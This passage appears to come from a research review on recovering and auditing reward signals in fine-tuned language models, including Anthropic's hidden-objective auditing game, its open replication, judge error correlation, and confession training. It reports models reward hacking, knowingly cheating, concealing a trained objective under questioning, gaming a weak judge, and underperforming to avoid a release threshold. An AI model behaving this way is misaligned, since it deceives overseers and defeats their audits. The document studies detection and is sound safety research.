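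The uncited quotations were part of a broader problem. The researchers described a more general trait, which was to invent specific, plausible details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 16% of pairs.

A recovered reward would probably reveal only one of these two flaws, the reward for invented details. Such details are common in ordinary model output, so training could easily reinforce them. But none of the original responses that the researchers checked had triple spaces, so a policy trained on Skywork's scores might never try them, and its behaviour would show no trace of the bonus. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy make the same point about their biases in general. An investigator who tests a recovered reward this way should use a separate reward network rather than the log-ratio,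 because the log-ratio can change a great deal with the rewriter's choice of words.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six possible hacking mechanisms from 50 pairs of responses scored by another reward model. Training reward models on data built around such mechanisms made them more robust to the superficial cues involved.

### Sorting features before looking at the reward

Features can also be judged before they are recovered. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) divided features into targets, which training was supposed to teach, and spoilers, which it might teach by accident. They studied 160,800 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, which were the two targets. The 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment.

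GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had, and the researchers fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's score from those marks, with a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient of a feature, which they call its imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. They compared a reward model before and after training on the Anthropic data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore led the reward model to give higher scores for harmlessness, a target feature, but eloquence still raised the score.

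The same regression would work on a recovered reward, but whether a feature is a spoiler depends on what the designers want. For example, eloquence may be irrelevant in safety training, but the designers of a writing assistant would want it.

Revel and colleagues chose their 19 features themselves. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find what a preference dataset encodes without specifying features in advance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2025) compresses such a dataset into a short list of written principles. An investigator could compare either result with the features of a recovered reward. If the raters' choices already favour padding, the developer needs to change the raters' instructions.

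### A written specification as the standard

Some developers publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives the judge a text to apply. According to *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against specifications one statement at a time, refusals under the Model Spec should usually be a single sentence containing a brief apology and a brief statement that the model can't help. If a recovered reward favoured refusals with a paragraph of moral commentary, an investigator could call that unwanted without relying on anyone's taste.

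A specification is evidence only about the goal of the developer who adopted it. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's specification better than others overall, but did poorly on its statement about refusals because many of their refusals were long and could sound judgmental. Anthropic had not trained its models to OpenAI's standard, so this poor result isn't evidence of a flaw in the models' proxy reward.

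The refusal statement also complicates the diagnosis by Beigi and colleagues. Seven of the 19 features they flagged for over-refusal were refusal templates, but under OpenAI's specification, a model should use a short template when a request deserves refusal. These templates are a fault only on harmless prompts, so an investigator should test them on harmful and harmless prompts separately, as in the repair experiment, which measured both refusal rates.

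Applying a specification takes judgement, too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three AI models assessed 5,000 responses against the Model Spec with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Most disagreements arose because the models read the principles differently, such as whether leaving out some of the facts breaks a rule about being factual. A specification may also have no rule about a habit like mentioning goblins.

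### The judge as another proxy

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is itself a fine-tuned language model, so using its verdicts may merely replace one proxy with another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides good evidence for this concern. It tested judges and reward models for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including an earlier Claude model and the same Skywork reward model, remained highly susceptible to several of them.

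Whether the judge's verdict on a feature is correct can depend on the designers' goal. In one test, a user asked whether the rapper Tupac was alive and hiding in Cuba, and the rewriter took a refusal and added a suggestion to see a mental health professional. The judge usually preferred replies without this suggestion, and the researchers agreed that the trait was undesirable. But a designer who worried most about vulnerable users might want the suggestion there.

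A judge doesn't have to be right about everything to be useful. It has to be right often enough in the cases where the proxy is wrong. Suppose the proxy and the judge each make the wrong choice between two responses with probability e, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. Then

P(judge wrong | proxy wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

If the proxy and the judge are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, the judge catches 92% of the proxy's errors. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.56, it catches only about 40%. The judge would have the same accuracy on a benchmark in either case.

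*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the figure of 0.56, measured for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model was 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so if one of them had provided the training reward, another would be a poor auditor.

A less accurate judge may catch more errors. The errors of frontier models had a correlation of 0.07 with those of five small open models, which were wrong about 34% of the time. Based on these averages, a small model would flag about 55% of a frontier model's errors, while another frontier model would flag 40%. The small model would also wrongly flag about a third of the frontier model's correct choices, while another frontier model would wrongly flag fewer than 4%. A developer could use the small model's flags to decide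 which features people should review, but not to reject a feature.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. With an average error correlation of ρ, n judges provide roughly as much statistical evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The ten judges in the main experiment by Hossain and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. The three frontier judges were worth 1.4.

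Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of judge. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared defences against sycophancy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. A defence that relied on disagreement between reward models left a Llama model sycophantic 47.6% of the time, against 36.4% for their own method. They attribute this to biases that the reward models share because they learned from the same data.

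In a study by Revel and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, seems to have sided with the reward model against human raters. In 18% of pairs, both versions of the reward model scored the response the rater had rejected above the one the rater had chosen. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference in these pairs, it agreed with the rater only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in pairs where both versions agreed with the rater. The raters may have made mistakes, since many of the pairs were hard to tell apart. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also misjudge harmlessness in the same way, and their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers warn that using language models to assess the alignment of other language models can be circular.

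As a remedy, Hossain and colleagues propose a small set of examples with trusted labels, which a developer can use to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. For this purpose, the labels should come from the designers or from people with time to check the facts. A judge also stops being independent once the developer trains on its verdicts, because it is then part of the proxy. The next audit needs a different judge.

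### Flaws that the check misses

Recovering the reward is useful even when a judge can read the responses, partly because some flaws are invisible in a single response. One mention of a goblin in a ChatGPT answer is harmless, and a judge might even find it charming. A recovered feature can show that training favoured goblins across thousands of answers, so the designers can object to the pattern.

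The investigator still has to include the flaw in the list of features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested this step by adding an artificial bonus or penalty for three traits, such as opening with "Sure". Their language model was most likely to suggest the right trait when many of the sampled responses had it and many did not. If nearly every response has a trait, or none does, the samples offer little contrast. A flaw can also be hard to describe, or to add to a response without changing everything else.

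A list of recovered features also leaves out anything the proxy neither rewarded nor penalised. If the designers wanted warnings about dangerous drug combinations, but the reward model gave responses the same score with or without them, the list may contain no feature for these warnings, and the judge has nothing to reject. To find such omissions, the investigator has to start from the specification, write counterfactual pairs for each statement in it, and check whether the recovered reward is higher for the version that complies.

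### A worked example

Suppose an investigator has recovered a reward from a general-purpose assistant and tests seven features with counterfactual pairs. The first six features come from the recovered reward, and the seventh comes from the developer's specification. Each feature's weight is the average change in recovered reward when a rewriter adds that feature. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Judge prefers the version with it | Conclusion |
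|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.0 | 96% | Wanted |
| Repeating points already made | +0.5 | 12% | Unwanted, so remove it from the reward |
| Refusing a harmful request | +0.6 | 93% | Wanted |
| Refusing a harmless request | +0.4 | 4% | Unwanted, so correct it without touching the row above |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | +0.2 | 50% | Ask the designers whether they mind it in most answers |
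| Confident wording | +0.3 | 71% | Uncertain, because the judge may share the raters' mistake |
| Warning about a dangerous drug combination | 0.0 | 95% | Wanted, but missing from the proxy reward |

To resolve the confident-wording case, the investigator could have people check the facts in 100 pairs. If the judge chose the confident version about as often when the answer was false as when it was true, its 71% would reflect a bias toward confident wording, and the investigator should set that verdict aside and ask the designers.

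## What the model itself knows about the designers' goal

The fine-tuned model is another possible source of evidence about the designers' goal, because it can contain accurate information about that goal even when its behaviour serves a different one. Similarly, a student who copies homework usually knows that the teacher wanted the work done properly. A reward recovered from the student's behaviour would favour copying, but the student might still be able to tell us what the teacher wanted.

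A model pursues a goal if its behaviour consistently serves that goal, including in situations unlike its training. It represents a goal as wanted if it contains the information that somebody wants it, even if that information doesn't affect its behaviour. In the four-response example, the tuned model writes long responses 73% of the time. It might have no information about the designers' attitude to length, or it might correctly say, if asked, that they didn't care about length. The recovered length bonus would be 0.5 in both cases. The model could have learned the designers' attitude from pretraining text or a written specification rather than from the proxy reward.

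There is some evidence that models distinguish the proxy reward from the designers' intent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, monitored models' written reasoning to find reward hacking in its own evaluations. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that the systems were aware that their cheating was not what users intended, and cheated anyway. If so, a reward recovered from these systems would favour cheating, even though the systems, if they answered truthfully, would say that users did not want it.

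### A model trained to please reward models

Anthropic built a model with a known gap between what it pursued and what it had learned its designers wanted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make. Two of these were scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and scoring answers lower for recommending a doctor.

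The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about these biases, such as news articles, company memos and paper abstracts. Many of the documents cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on example responses that exploited 47 of the biases, leaving out any in which the other five could have come up. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had the same 47 biases.

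After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the biases about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. It had learned what reward models supposedly liked but did not yet act on it. After fine-tuning that rewarded 47 of the biases, it exploited those much more often, and also the five that fine-tuning had never rewarded. When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the rest of the training, the behaviour spread much less to the unrewarded biases. The model was therefore using what it had read about reward models to choose its behaviour.

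Another test used biases that appeared nowhere in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks, then asked about a different article. The fine-tuned model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. To check whether the model would adopt any group's preferences, the researchers also tried articles about other groups, such as mathematicians. The model adopted reward models' supposed preferences more often than those of other groups, a difference that was close to zero before fine-tuning.

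Together, these results are strong evidence that the model had an objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The researchers designed the documents and the rewards to create this objective, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces it, and Turner doubts that it does.

The model sometimes revealed its objective when asked about its behaviour, so the researchers also trained it not to. One of the 47 biases was that reward models give very low scores to any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and rewarded it for not doing so.

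### Why a list of rewarded features misses the objective

Suppose one model has learned 52 separate habits, and another does whatever it believes reward models favour. Write fᵢ for how strongly a response shows trait i. The first model's reward is a sum with fixed weights:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₂f₅₂

In the second model's reward, each weight depends on a belief bᵢ, which is 1 if the model believes that reward models favour the trait, −1 if it believes that they penalise it, and 0 otherwise:

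b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … (over every trait the model might learn about)

As long as the beliefs stay the same, suitable fixed weights make the two sums equal. The models then behave identically, and inverting either one gives the same list of bonuses and penalties. The models differ only when a belief changes.

Invented numbers show how an investigator could miss this. Suppose both models and their common reference model use code blocks in 10% of answers to ordinary questions. The recovered bonus for code blocks is then zero for both. Now add the article about code blocks to the prompt. The reference model and the model with fixed habits stay at 10%, but the other model rises to 40%. Its recovered bonus is now

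β · log( (0.4/0.6) / (0.1/0.9) ) = 1.79β

The log-ratio can therefore reveal the difference, but only on prompts that change the model's beliefs about reward models. An investigator who uses prompts like those in training has no reason to include articles that would do this. A separate reward network fitted to ordinary responses would have to extrapolate to prompts containing such an article.

An investigator who also had the simulated reward model could get a clue from the five held-out biases on ordinary prompts. That reward model neither rewarded nor penalised those five traits, while a reward recovered from the policy should favour them. The two rewards would differ because the model had pursued its own, broader idea of the proxy, and this difference would take the recovered reward further from the intended goal.

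### Four teams look for the objective

Anthropic then gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. After an open-ended investigation, each team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-out biases, and list related behaviours. A team succeeded if it attributed the habit to the model's knowledge of reward model biases and found more than 90% of the 52 biases.

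Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, much as a developer's own staff would. The data included a sample of 4.5 million pretraining texts, about 450 of which were the synthetic documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts and read its responses.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature inside the model linked to reward model biases | 1.5 |
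| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours, prefilled answers, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and responses only | Not discovered | More than 70 |

Team 1 had trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations, using the same kind of network that Beigi and colleagues used on a recovered reward. One researcher ran a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" through the model and looked at which features became active. One of these features was most active on training texts about reward model biases, which led directly to the synthetic documents.

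Team 2 first catalogued strange behaviours by chatting with the model. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to do something reward models supposedly rewarded, such as recommending a film. Related features led the team to some training examples in which the researchers had accidentally left the model's private notes. When the team eventually gave the model a list of the behaviours, one of the most active features was about reward model biases.

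Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. The team began the answer as a hidden note listing what the model should remember not to mention. Across hundreds of continuations, the model kept mentioning reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when another search happened to turn up a synthetic document, because the model tended to reuse the same fictional names.

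Team 4 noticed many oddities, and the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. The team couldn't rule out that Anthropic had trained the model to produce each odd behaviour directly. A reward recovered from the model's responses to ordinary prompts would have left the same possibility open.

The model already had the missing information. When the researchers asked it directly about the Oxford study, it described the paper and listed all 52 biases. Team 4 could have asked the same question, but didn't know that the study existed.

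The game was easier than a real audit in one important respect, because documents in the training data stated the key facts outright, and nobody writes such documents about a flaw that raters and developers haven't noticed. The evidence for sparse autoencoders is also weaker than Team 1's speed suggests. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using Team 1's sentence, ranked a synthetic document 20th among all the texts. But the autoencoders' features also worked where that search generally failed, for instance when the investigator had only an example of the model's behaviour, such as a recipe with unexpected chocolate.

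### The open replication and Diff Mining

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents but replaced the later training stages with DPO on pairs of responses, one exploiting many biases and the other few. This model also exploited the held-out biases, but a version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not generalise to them.

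Before the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, it could explain its behavior well. Asked why it had given odds alongside a percentage and ended by recommending documentaries, it cited biases in reward models and added that these "do not reflect actual human preferences". The model was therefore pursuing a goal that, by its own account, differed from what people wanted. After the concealment training, it called the odds format helpful and the recommendations valuable. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the AI system questioning it had information about the objective. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, or complete a text about "the assistant", had partly worked on Anthropic's original model but failed on this one.

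Token probabilities still revealed a good deal. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared this model with its base model on unrelated text. At each position, they subtracted the base model's logit for every possible next token from the tuned model's and listed the tokens with the largest increases. They then counted how often each token appeared across the lists. They recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and the top 100 tokens at each position.

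The method is closely related to the log-ratio. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. For a token v that follows a text x, this gives

tuned logit − base logit = log( π(v|x) / π₀(v|x) ) + a constant for the text x

The constant is the same for every token at that position, so ranking tokens by the difference in logits gives the same order as ranking them by the log-ratio. Christian and colleagues found that this ranking is mostly noise for a single prompt. Counting over many positions reduces the noise, because meaningless fluctuations rarely push the same token up the ranking thousands of times.

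The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases, even though nobody had searched for particular ones. They included "chocolate", "decimal", "population" and the names of several chemical elements. The model tended to add atomic numbers after the element names. Names of colours appeared with Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a held-out bias about Spanish answers.

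The top four tokens were all variants of "AI", which Kocher and colleagues interpret as the biases' common theme, since every bias concerns AI reward models. But an auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't infer from "AI" alone that the model was trying to please reward models. The tokens also indicate topics without the direction of the preference. For example, "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth, but it doesn't show that reward models supposedly penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code.

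The comparison also picks up the effect of training on the documents, because a model that had read about the biases but never exploited them might produce many of the same tokens. Comparing the final model with the version saved just after that training would remove much of what the model had only read and leave more of what later training made it do. An auditor needs both comparisons to separate what the model knows from what it pursues.

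### Asking the model about itself

The replicated model is also a good test of direct questions, because researchers know the right answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked it and the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the model had an objective to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The replicated model, which had this objective, answered no, while ordinary Llama, which had no such training, answered yes.

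In the published table, the trained model answered correctly on only 3 of the 11 questions where the correct answer was an admission. It said it had a hidden objective but not a secret one, and falsely admitted to a secret plan to take over the world. In a separate test of four other traits, ordinary Llama falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two newer Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. An admission from this Llama model is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless models with the trait admit it much more than a fifth of the time.

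To train models to report on themselves more accurately, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own behaviour. With the adapter attached, the replicated model reported 16 of the 52 biases when asked 100 general questions, compared with 2 without it. But the model never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. The adapter's training had paired each model with a single behaviour, so it may have taught models to report habits but not a purpose behind them.

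In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to add an "honest persona" that switches on only after the model has answered and then reviews the answer. They tested it on a set of responses, half of which exploited the invented biases. For comparison, they had an ordinary Llama model with no information about the biases review the same responses.

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses flagged |
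|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% |

If half of the responses are biased, one flagged by either ordinary Llama or the persona has about a 95% chance of being biased. A response judged clean still has a 35% chance of being biased if ordinary Llama judged it, but only a 3% chance if the persona did. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several wordings of the review request. The gap is still good evidence that the persona used information from inside the model, especially as its written reviews often named the exact bias.

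The persona sometimes described the bias correctly but, unlike the researchers, considered exploiting it legitimate and passed the response. It was also poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case there is nothing to report.

Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it more likely to disclose a hidden objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples of such admissions, and the models then disclosed hidden objectives under questioning almost every time. However, those objectives came from instructions in the prompt, so the models only had to disclose text they could read. An objective that training has spread through the weights is likely to be harder to report.

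### Rewarding confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a way to make such reports part of reinforcement learning. After the model gives its main answer, it is told to write a confession, which a separate reward model scores only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. The confession must list everything the answer should have done, including unstated requirements, then assess whether the answer did each of these things and note any uncertainties. The list is the model's account of the intended goal, and the assessment compares its behaviour with that account.

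OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers as training went on, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

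In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by comparing each strategy's chance of success. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a hack passes 50%, so training favours the hack. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line of code that implements the hack, which the judge can easily confirm. An honest confession earns more reward on average whenever the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials.

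This condition is least likely to hold for flaws that a recovered reward picks up from the raters. Suppose the confession judge shares the raters' view that a padded answer is thorough. It might accept "the answer met the requirement to be thorough" 90% of the time and "I added padding" 30% of the time. Training would then favour denying the padding. A confession with no admitted fault is also about as hard to check as the original answer, because the judge has no specific fault to look for.

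The follow-up work had mixed results. With a newer version of the training, models that had misbehaved more often reported that they had failed an objective, instead of only expressing uncertainty about it. But results seemed to get worse in a test where a model had a reason to underperform, because it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. In most of the apparent failures, the model reported giving wrong answers but left out its aim of staying below the threshold, as also happened with the introspection adapter.

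Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without mentioning problems that nobody thought to ask about. Most missed confessions in OpenAI's original tests came from genuine confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore most useful when the model has understood the goal and taken a shortcut, and less useful when it has misunderstood the goal, which is when designers most need another source of information.

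### What would corroborate a report

Even a sincere and sensible answer may not reflect any knowledge of these particular designers. Almost any current assistant, asked what its developers want, will probably mention being helpful, honest and harmless, because companies have published those aims many times. Similarly, the replicated model's remark about human preferences may only repeat the synthetic documents, which described the biases as mistakes.

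Ana's and Ben's models are identical, so they would give the same answer about what their designer wanted. A model's answer can distinguish the two designers only if their goals also reached the models by some route other than the proxy reward. A developer could test this by training two copies on the same rewards but with documents that describe different intentions. These intentions would concern details that companies don't usually publish, such as how long an answer should be. The copies' reports contain information about their own designers if each copy correctly reports its own designer's intention, but not if both give the usual industry answer.

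A second report from the same model adds little if it repeats the first. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a structured self-report that a model wrote together with its answer, and found that the record repeated the account in the prose. Lie detectors are not yet an adequate substitute. Cooney and colleagues tested three that use activations or token probabilities. On models prompted to lie, their median accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On models that had learned to lie in training, it was 0.50 to 0.65. Reading the models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models that revealed their hidden beliefs there.

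Giving the model a task that requires the knowledge is more convincing evidence of what it knows than asking it directly. One of the models in that study had learned to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. It said it had no information when asked directly, but chose feminine forms when asked to translate the user's first-person sentence into French. To test whether a model knows the designers' goal, an investigator could ask it to write instructions for new raters or grade another model's answers, then compare the results with notes that the designers had kept out of training.

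A report about what the model pursues should also predict its behaviour in new situations. One of the replicated model's three correct admissions was that it would exploit a new reward model bias if it learned of one. An investigator can test this by adding an article about an invented bias to the prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment, and checking whether the model's answers change.
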